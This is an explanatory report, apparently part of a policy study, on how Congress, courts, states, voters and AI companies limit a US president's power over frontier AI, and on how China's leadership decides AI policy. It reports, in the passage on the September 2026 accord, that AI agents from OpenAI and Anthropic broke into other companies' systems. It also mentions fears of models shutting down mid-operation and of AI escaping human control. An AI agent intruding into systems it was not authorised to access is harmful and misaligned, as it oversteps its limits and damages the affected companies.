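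Every bill that Congress hasn't passed by then will lapse. That includes the proposals from Obernolte and Trahan, Hawley and Blumenthal, and the Senate negotiators, as well as the chip measures if the defence bill fails. Their supporters can reintroduce them, but the bills will go to new committee chairs. Cantwell would normally take over the Commerce Committee from Cruz, which should improve the prospects for independent testing and make a weak federal standard less likely. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries has cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party wants to do on AI.

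Trump will still have the veto. To override it, a party with 51 senators and 218 representatives would need another 16 senators and 72 representatives from the other side. Ending debate on most bills also takes 60 Senate votes, so even a bill Trump would sign would need some Republican support. Democrats will probably have more success attaching AI rules to spending and defence bills, as Republicans did with the chip measures. Even then, Trump's officials would run any safety tests that a new law required.

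## What courts can stop, and how quickly

A company that objects to a president's order about AI can sue, and judges can act much faster than Congress, though they can only decide the cases people bring them. Anthropic sued in March 2026, and within three weeks a judge had suspended a federal ban on its products. Six months later, a different court let the Pentagon keep a closely related ban.

### What a court needs before it can act

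Anyone who sues must have standing, which means a concrete injury that the government caused and that a ruling could put right. A company that loses contracts because of a president's order has standing, but a citizen who fears that a new model will disable a power grid almost certainly doesn't, because the harm is speculative and everyone else faces it too. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists who believed the government was intercepting their calls lacked standing because they couldn't show that it was. Members of Congress also usually lack standing to sue a president for ignoring a law they voted for.

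This makes approvals of chip exports very hard to challenge. Most opponents of the H200 sales are legislators and security experts, who haven't lost anything a court would recognise. Even Nvidia would struggle to contest a refusal, because Congress exempted export licensing from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to sue federal agencies.

The plaintiff also needs a legal claim, for example that an order violates the Constitution or that an agency skipped a legally required step. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, judges can cancel an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Act doesn't cover the president personally, so plaintiffs generally sue the departments that carry out the president's orders.

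A judge can issue a preliminary injunction, which suspends the government's action while the case continues, if the plaintiff seems likely to win and would otherwise suffer lasting harm. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), judges generally can't extend an injunction beyond the plaintiffs, so one that protects an AI company may not protect its competitors from the same action.

Once a court issues an order, the government still has to obey it. Courts have no enforcement officers of their own and rely on marshals, who work for the Justice Department.

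### If a president seized a model

In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, 55 days after his order. He gave the mills back the same day, and the steelworkers then went on strike for more than seven weeks.

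Lawyers still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case, which sorted presidential actions into three categories. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend on events. A president's power is weakest when acting against the will of Congress, because the president can then rely only on constitutional powers that Congress can't limit. Jackson put Truman in this third category, partly because Congress had considered in 1947 whether to let presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it.

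Suppose a president sends officials to take a copy of a company's unreleased AI model for the military. If Congress had passed a law allowing this, the company would probably be left to argue about compensation, which the Constitution requires when the government takes private property. If Congress had rejected such a law, or had told the Pentagon to obtain models only by contract, the president would have to claim the power to take the model anyway as commander in chief. The Supreme Court rejected much the same claim from Truman during the Korean War.

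It is less clear how judges would classify a seizure under today's laws. The original Defense Production Act let the president requisition property needed for defence, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953. A company would argue that the expiry shows Congress no longer wants presidents to have it. The government could cite the Act's surviving power to allocate materials and facilities, as well as the Selective Service Act of 1948, which lets a president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. Congress wrote the 1948 law with factories and mines in mind, so a judge would have to decide whether it covers a model's weights.

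A ruling would also help an AI company less than it helped the steel companies. Truman could return the steel mills, but if officials copied a model, the company would still have the original and would want the government to delete every other copy. A judge could order that but would find it hard to check, especially on classified networks. The military could also have used the model many times in 55 days, the time between the steel seizure and the Supreme Court's ruling.

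### The tariff ruling and emergency powers

The Supreme Court took a similarly strict view of presidential power in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to put tariffs on goods from nearly every country. The Act lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency, but the Court held, six to three, that this doesn't include the power to tax them.

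Three of the six justices in the majority, Chief Justice John Roberts and two other conservatives, relied partly on the principle that Congress has to speak clearly before a president can claim a power of vast economic importance. The other three, all liberals, thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented, argued that the principle shouldn't apply to foreign affairs, where Congress has traditionally given presidents broad discretion.

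The ruling didn't change the president's power under IEEPA to block dealings with foreigners, so a president could probably still stop Chinese companies from renting American computing power. But a fee on foreign use of American models would now be much harder to defend under IEEPA. The ruling didn't affect Trump's 25% tariff on H200 chips, which he imposed under a different trade law.

The reasoning in *Learning Resources* could also matter if a president read the Defense Production Act broadly to justify halting a training run. Judges would probably ask why Congress never mentioned such a power. But the Act expressly concerns national defence, where judges tend to defer more to the president, and the Supreme Court hasn't decided any case about emergency powers over AI.

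Lower courts had ruled against Trump's tariffs by the end of May 2025, but the tariffs stayed in force during the appeals, and importers paid well over $100 billion. When Trump finally lost the case, he announced replacement tariffs under another statute within hours. An administration with two possible statutes can use the second after losing on the first, or use both at once, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

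### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the dispute over Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the model since 2024 under Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. When the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses" in late 2025, Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

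Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing. The company also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, so "lawful" was too weak a limit. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

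Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the armed forces use a tool, within the law. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and main negotiator, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. An officer in the middle of an operation would have good reason to dislike that arrangement.

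On February 27, 2026, after the company refused Hegseth's ultimatum, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with the company, even work unrelated to defence. He then signed two designations dated March 3, one under 10 U.S.C. 3252 and one under 41 U.S.C. 4713.

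Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that it needed two suits because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could review one of the designations, and that court generally couldn't hear the rest of the complaint. The other suit went to Rita Lin, a district judge in San Francisco.

| Date in 2026 | Days after the directives | Event |
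|---|---|---|
| February 27 | 0 | Trump and Hegseth announce their bans |
| March 26 | 27 | Lin suspends both bans and the section 3252 designation |
| April 8 | 40 | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the section 4713 designation |
| August 27 | 181 | Lin rules for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| September 25 | 210 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the section 4713 designation, two to one |

The government largely complied with Lin's injunction. The law firm Wiley (2026) reports in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* that the agency in charge of federal purchasing restored access to Anthropic's products on April 3, a day after the order took effect. Michael said the administration still considered Anthropic a risk while it appealed, according to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities*. That didn't necessarily defy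 the injunction, because Lin (2026) had written in it that the Pentagon didn't have to use Claude and could switch to other suppliers by lawful means. The section 4713 designation was also still in force.

The injunction came quickly, but still too late to prevent some of the damage. Before the court issued it, over a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they had doubts about working with the company, and a partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had switched to a competitor's model for a job with the Food and Drug Administration.

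Neither case is necessarily over. On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. They hadn't decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that they probably would rehear it, since the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, both sides had agreed to pause the government's appeal of the March injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was also expected to appeal the August judgment.

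### Why the two courts disagreed

The courts applied different statutes, and only section 3252 requires an "adversary". Lin concluded that Congress had covert attacks in mind in section 3252, and that a company doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The list of threats in section 4713 ends with "or otherwise manipulate".

Those words mattered a great deal in the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, even without a bad motive. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority cared about "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court.

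Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the rest of the list, including sabotage and malicious functions, showed that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive acts. She also warned that, on the majority's reading, any contractor able and willing to enforce a limit the Pentagon finds unreasonable would count as a risk. This is a serious problem because software licences routinely limit what customers can do. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it was worried about. But there is a practical argument for the majority's reading, since a system that stops working in a battle is equally dangerous whether or not its maker meant harm.

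The difference in the statutes' wording can't explain why the courts disagreed about retaliation, because the First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for its speech under any statute. A plaintiff has to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government can still win by proving that it would have taken the same action regardless of the speech.

The government told Lin that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract terms without speaking publicly. She didn't believe it. The Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for years and had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance during that time. In his announcement, the day after Amodei published a statement about the dispute, Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In a risk memo written the following Monday, the Pentagon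 complained that Anthropic had become increasingly hostile "through the press". On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The D.C. Circuit's majority rejected the retaliation claim. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation a reasonable response to Anthropic's refusal to allow the two uses. This reasoning is partly persuasive, because the refusal was a business decision as well as an opinion, and the Pentagon had no reason to exclude Anthropic until the company refused. But the business decision alone explains only why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, not why Hegseth tried to stop private companies from buying it too.

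The judges also saw the technical risk differently. The Pentagon had warned in its memo that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests every new version first. By the summer, the government had stopped defending that claim before Lin and was arguing instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. She replied that this was true of any AI supplier.

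Katsas and Rao gave that uncertainty more weight. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Rao described it as "a fundamental black box". In his written opinion, Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". His worry is reasonable, but an unpredictable model could fail in battle under any contract terms. The Pentagon could exclude every maker of frontier AI if opacity alone justified excluding a supplier.

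Lin had more to check because section 3252 and its regulations set specific conditions. The Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence was supposed to assess the risk, but Michael did it while negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth also had to tell Congress what milder measures he had considered, but his letters didn't mention any. A law that merely let the secretary exclude suppliers "for national security" would have given Lin far fewer grounds for ruling against him.

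Anthropic lost one claim in California, the one most like *Youngstown*, which was that Trump had no authority from Congress or the Constitution to order every agency to stop using its products. Judge Lin held that Anthropic hadn't shown he had clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. She still blocked agencies from carrying out the order, because it punished speech and gave Anthropic no chance to respond. If a president quietly told agencies to choose other suppliers and gave routine reasons, the decision would be much harder to challenge successfully in court.

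### Should judges defer on military matters?

In a brief quoted by Law & Crime, the government told the D.C. Circuit that judicial deference is "at its apex" when a secretary predicts a threat to national security. A defence secretary has intelligence and technical staff that a judge lacks. Voters can hold a president responsible for a lost battle but can't remove a federal judge who contributed to it.

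Wrongly blocking a government decision may also do more harm than wrongly leaving it in place. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reported that when the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply in wartime. Anthropic would lose money if the court wrongly left the ban in place, but soldiers might die if it wrongly lifted the ban and Claude failed during an operation. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* agreed that the judges were right to be cautious, but argued that suspending the designation wouldn't have forced the government to use Claude.

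The court's comparison is considerably weaker because the Pentagon could have stopped using Claude under ordinary purchasing rules, whether or not the designation stood. The comparison also leaves out other companies. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and a supplier that fears this may keep quiet about a fault in its own model. The Pentagon would then know less about the tools it relies on.

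Just Security argues that judges shouldn't defer when national security is a pretext for punishing someone. It cites the case of Mark Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers. A judge ordered his security clearance restored after finding that the government had revoked it in retaliation for his work. Judges can often test a motive without military expertise by comparing dates, emails and public statements, as Lin did.

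The argument for deference is most convincing for the choice of which model the military should use, and Lin didn't interfere with that choice. The argument is least convincing for Hegseth's ban on private dealings with Anthropic, since the government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised the ban.

### Secrecy and delay

Lin could examine the Pentagon's reasons because the government filed its whole record publicly. But the state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence from a lawsuit if disclosing it would endanger national security, and some cases end because neither side can argue them without that evidence.

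The state secrets privilege comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the air force's accident report. The air force said the report would reveal secret equipment, and the Supreme Court let the air force withhold it without the justices reading it. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and revealed little about the equipment.

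A dispute about a dangerous model could easily raise the same problem. A company that thought the National Security Agency had wrongly labelled its model a covered frontier model might never see the classified test it was contesting. Judges can read classified evidence in private, but they will find errors harder to spot without an expert from the other side to question it.

Appeals can also undo a quick victory. In 2025 a judge ordered the government to stop dismantling Voice of America, the state-funded broadcaster. An appeals panel suspended part of that order, and Lawfare reported that the administration fired 600 contractors before the full court had acted. An AI company that won an injunction against a halt to its training run could lose the injunction within days, then wait months for a final ruling. Even if the halt was illegal, it might last as long as the president had wanted.

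### Making a president act

Judges are much more reluctant to order officials to act than to block something the government has already done, as Lin did. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row sought to make the Food and Drug Administration act against the drugs used in lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. A lawsuit to make Trump use the Defense Production Act against a dangerous training run would also fail, because the Act allows a president to use its powers but doesn't require it.

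Courts can enforce a clear duty, but slowly. In 1999 a group of organisations asked the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that it had to reconsider. The first standards followed in 2010, under a new president who wanted them.

If Congress required the Energy Department to test every frontier model before release, a judge could order a reluctant department to run the tests. Someone with standing would still have to sue, and a developer that could release its model sooner without the tests would have no reason to do so. The judge also couldn't tell the department what to conclude from the tests.

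## States, voters and AI companies as limits on Washington

A state can regulate frontier AI even if Congress does nothing and the president would rather leave the industry alone. Congress and the courts, by contrast, mostly block things a president wants to do. A company that wants customers in California has to follow California's rules, and because companies train one model for the whole country, a rule in one big state can change how they work everywhere.

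### What the state laws require

California has enacted more AI rules since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). Its main law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. The strictest requirements apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same computing threshold as in Biden's reporting rule. These companies must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They also can't punish employees who warn about such risks.

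New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has the same revenue threshold but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, and it sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

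Under these requirements, the company in the opening example would have to publish how it handles a risk like an attack on the power grid, but it could continue its training run. States also don't control chip exports or what the Pentagon does with a model. The laws mainly give information to outsiders, including federal officials, who stopped receiving the reports required by Biden's order when Trump revoked it.

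### Attempts to override the states

Congress can displace state laws by passing a federal one, which lawyers call preemption. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Supporters warned that the United States would lose the AI race to China without it. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). The margin somewhat exaggerates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail.

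Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In an order he signed on December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he complained that fifty sets of rules make compliance hard, particularly for start-ups. This complaint doesn't fit the frontier laws well, since few start-ups reach their $500 million revenue threshold. He ordered the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" ones within 90 days. States with laws on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money.

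He also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to look for ways federal rules could displace state ones. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) pointed out that the order doesn't preempt any state law by itself. It has an effect only if a court rules against a state, Congress passes a statute, or the state backs down.

A year later, the results are modest. The Justice Department created its task force in January 2026. But more than a month after the March 11 deadline, neither the Commerce Department's list nor the FTC's guidance had been completed or announced, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

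The Justice Department first intervened in April, when it moved to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on "algorithmic discrimination". It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended differences between groups but permitted some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The lawsuit may have hastened the change, but Colorado's politicians had been arguing about the law since they passed it in 2024.

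In August the department supported xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people. It warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry but took no side on whether the judge should suspend the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Neither lawsuit concerns the frontier AI laws. A challenge to SB 53 on the ground that it burdens interstate commerce would also have to contend with a 2023 Supreme Court decision that upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, even though nearly all the pork came from other states.

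The FTC voted in July to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law.

The threat to withhold money is harder to assess. Neenan (2026) reported in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* that about $21 billion remained in the broadband programme in September. At the end of that month, states were still waiting to hear how they could use all of it. In November California accepted $1.4 billion but told the Commerce Department that the grant's terms didn't override state laws. Neenan (2026) reported in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* that the administration gave this objection little weight. California has the money for now, but the two sides disagree about what the state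 agreed to.

A federal statute would be a more serious threat to the state laws. The draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June would have barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar only new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but those are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

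In November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would leave stronger state laws in force and displace weaker ones. Someone would then have to decide which law is stronger. A state law might require incident reports within 72 hours but impose small fines, while the federal law allowed 15 days and imposed large ones.

### When public opinion reaches a president

Public opinion limits a president when enough people would vote differently because of an issue, or when the president expects them to. In a nationwide Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 17 to 20, 2026, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026), which carried the Reuters report, paraphrases the questions and doesn't give the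 sample size, which is reason for some caution about the numbers. Respondents may also have agreed that slowing down would be good without considering whether China would slow down too.

Even if a majority of voters want slower AI development, the issue may move few votes. If one in fifty of them switched parties over it, that would be 1.1% of voters. Each switch takes a vote from one party and gives it to the other, so the margin could move by 2.2 percentage points. This would decide a few close House races, but only if the candidates disagreed about AI and nearly all the switchers went the same way.

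Trump has less reason than most politicians to worry about this, because the Constitution bars him from being elected again. He would feel the damage mainly through his party. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump increasingly treats American AI dominance as central to his legacy, which gives him a reason to tolerate some unpopularity.

Opposition to data centres has a more immediate effect because it doesn't have to go through Washington. Residents object to higher electricity bills and the strain on local power supplies, and local governments often control the zoning and permits that a new site needs. By delaying construction, they can reduce the computing power available for frontier AI, even if nobody has objected on AI safety grounds. In his December order, Trump largely preserved this power by telling his advisers not to propose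 preempting state laws on data centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

When a journalist asked in September whether his support for data centres might hurt Republicans in the midterms, Trump answered that the companies would make communities "happy" and contribute a lot of money to them. He clearly saw the risk, but he kept the policy and promised company money to make it more popular.

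AI companies and their executives also spend money on politics. People who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest individual donations to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump fundraising committee, in 2025, The Straits Times reported. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million. Brockman also helped fund Leading the Future, a network of committees that opposes strict AI rules and started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, in early 2026. These sums may buy access, but it is hard to show that they changed a decision. Trump was already promoting fast AI development in his first week back in office, before the Brockmans' donation.

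There is little evidence that AI decided the midterms. Smith writes that it was rarely the main issue of the campaign. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, so we can infer almost nothing about AI's effect from the Democrats' victory. Panellists at a Broadband Breakfast event the day after the election thought voters had shown their opposition to data centres, but they attributed the backlash to concentrated power rather than to AI itself. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value after the vote, which may reflect what investors expected the new Congress to do but doesn't show why people had voted for it.

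### What companies can refuse

AI companies own the models, employ the people who understand them and control much of the computing power. A company is a veto player when a president needs something that nobody else can supply. Under the June testing order, for instance, the government gets early access to an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. The government also can't use the Defense Production Act to conscript a company's researchers.

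A company's refusal limits the government much less when a competitor will cooperate. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's contract terms, but other leading companies had reportedly accepted them, so the military could turn to those companies instead. AI companies rarely agree enough to act together, but if every frontier developer had refused, Hegseth would have had to compromise, do without the technology or try to compel them.

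A new law doesn't require companies' consent, so those that oppose it have to lobby or sue. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes what three of them told the Trump administration while it was writing its AI plan in early 2025. Google wanted federal preemption of state laws affecting frontier models. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the government and warned that a "patchwork" of rules could slow innovation. Anthropic warned that developers might have to relocate overseas if the United States didn't provide enough energy. Anthropic's warning is only partly credible, because a company that left would still need American chips, and Washington licenses their export.

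These requests also show that companies don't always limit a president. Google agreed with Trump on preemption, and xAI's two lawsuits gave his Justice Department cases to join. Companies have helped him against the states at least as much as they have restrained him.

### The accord of September 29, 2026

On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, though the White House's later statement lists xAI's parent, SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon aren't on the list. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and the signatories promised to work to prevent such break-ins.

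The accord's four voluntary steps originally had no dates. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Trump's task force and the companies agreed at a December 3 meeting on the following deadlines.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 |
| Hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 |
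| Set up technical safety controls | Plan by December 31, 2026; minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Have an independent board committee review compliance | January 31, 2027 |

A company could meet all of these deadlines without becoming much safer. It must hire an auditor by December 31, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The minimum standards are internal, so a company could set them low. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim to" hold the board review on time.

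The accord has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". If a company publicly promised an audit and never commissioned one, the FTC might be able to treat the promise as deceptive. But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, answers to Trump and helps lead the task force that negotiated the deadlines.

The signatories disagree about what the accord should lead to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", and the text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". David Sacks presented it as proof that companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If Sacks's view prevails, the accord could make regulation less likely, because Trump could cite it when people ask for a law. The accord does have one advantage over Illinois's law in that its outside auditors should start work about a year earlier.

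### Does competition with China rule out regulation?

In his December 2025 order, Trump argued that the United States is in a race with its adversaries for supremacy in AI, and that to win, its companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". Some people who want stricter safety rules accept part of this argument. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries who don't share American values.

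Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, rejects three assumptions behind the argument: that a lead gained through speed will last, that regulation slows companies down a lot, and that racing ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure.

On the first point, he cites a finding that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. If a lead disappears that quickly, giving up safety rules to extend it gains very little. The figure dates from early 2025, though, and test scores are only one measure of who is ahead. A short lead also makes delay more dangerous if the first country to reach some level of AI gains a lasting advantage. Officials in RAND's exercises disagreed about whether it would, and Abiri's figure isn't enough to resolve that disagreement.

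He also argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation, including a review which found that such regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. That research is only loosely relevant to a race measured in months, but his conclusion looks right for some AI rules. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can publish a safety framework without slowing its engineers much. A rule that delayed a release by two weeks would use up about a thirteenth of a six-month lead, and the loss wouldn't grow unless the rule also delayed work on the next model. Requiring a licence for every training run could cause much longer delays.

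His remaining objection is that unregulated AI would itself endanger the country, through cyberattacks, biological weapons and eventually systems that nobody can control. This is more convincing for accidents than for misuse, because American rules can make an American company contain its own model but can't stop a criminal from using a Chinese one.

Abiri thinks the race argument survives because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story. He may be right about their motives, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Some evidence also suggests that Beijing thinks similarly. In 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a plan to license every generative AI service, and the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage. But the regulators kept security assessments and compulsory algorithm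 filings, and Chinese companies continued to catch up.

Competition doesn't force leaders to avoid all regulation. Ninety-nine senators voted against the moratorium after hearing that the country would lose to China without it. Trump's decisions on testing suggest that competition can still weaken regulation, since he issued a weaker testing order after worrying about the American lead.

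## How China's leadership decides on AI

AI policy in China usually starts with experts and ministries and goes up through party commissions to Xi Jinping and the Politburo Standing Committee. It comes back down as instructions that ministries, local governments and companies carry out. Outsiders can follow how these instructions are carried out fairly well, because ministries publish rules and companies respond to them, but they see very little of how proposals move up to the leadership.

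### The bodies that matter

The Politburo has 24 members, and the seven most senior form its Standing Committee. In science policy, the next body down is the Central Science and Technology Commission, according to Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*. The party created this commission in 2023 to replace four groups. *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung, 2025) describes its main tasks as choosing major research projects, coordinating national laboratories and getting rival ministries to agree on a strategy. The Standing Committee then approves the strategy. The commission's director is Ding Xuexiang, a Standing Committee member who worked in Xi's personal office for about a decade.

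Another party commission handles the internet, including censorship and security. Its permanent office, the Cyberspace Administration, is also the regulator that assesses public chatbots. Three government bodies make most other AI decisions, and separate party and military groups deal with weapons research.

| Body | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Central Science and Technology Commission | Research strategy and major state projects |
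| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research funding and the commission's daily work |
| Cyberspace Administration | Online content, algorithm filings and chatbot assessments |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic plans, large building projects and some state investment funds |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | The use of AI in industry, and technical vetting of firms that want bank loans |

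None of these bodies controls all of frontier AI. If the leadership wanted to build an enormous data centre for one company, for example, the planning commission would have to approve the construction, and the Cyberspace Administration would still assess the company's chatbot.

### From a proposal to a rule

The order of events suggests that Xi's concern about people losing control of AI systems came from specialists below him, but no public document shows who persuaded him. China's 2024 AI safety framework warned about this risk, and a 2025 version went into more detail, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). Xi raised a similar danger in a closed Politburo meeting in January 2026 and in a public speech that July. By September, officials were writing rules for AI agents that would leave decisions with the user.

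Experts can reach the leadership through Politburo study sessions, which take place about every six weeks. An invited expert lectures, the members discuss the topic and Xi gives a speech. About a quarter of the current Politburo's sessions have been about technology, up from around 15% between 2018 and 2023, according to Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building “future industries”* (2026).

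These lectures probably don't change Xi's mind. The newsletter ChinaTalk reports that party staff choose the lecturer and hold as many as three rehearsals, and that one professor spent over three months preparing. It concludes that the sessions mostly broadcast views Xi already holds. The political scientist Victor Shih, who has talked to some of the lecturers, thinks the sessions are somewhat more substantive, because the leaders' questions after the lecture aren't scripted.

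Larger decisions go through a formal drafting process. In January 2025 the Politburo ordered a proposal for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. Xi described the process in a speech reprinted in Fujian Medical Products Administration's *理论学习参考* (2026), a study guide for the agency's party members. He led the drafting group, with Li Qiang, Wang Huning, Cai Qi and Ding as his deputies. The group worked under the seven-member Standing Committee, but all five men sat on that committee, so it was largely supervising itself. The government published the finished plan in March 2026.

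After Xi speaks, other party and state bodies have to show that they are paying attention. He addressed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. In June the industry ministry met to study his latest instructions and told its units to plan for both general and industry-specific models. In August the cabinet issued an "AI+" plan for putting AI into science, industry and public services. The party's journal *Qiushi* published his January 2026 speech on June 1, and Jishou University's *党委会第一议题学习资料* (2026) shows that the provincial university's party committee had it on the agenda for June 12.

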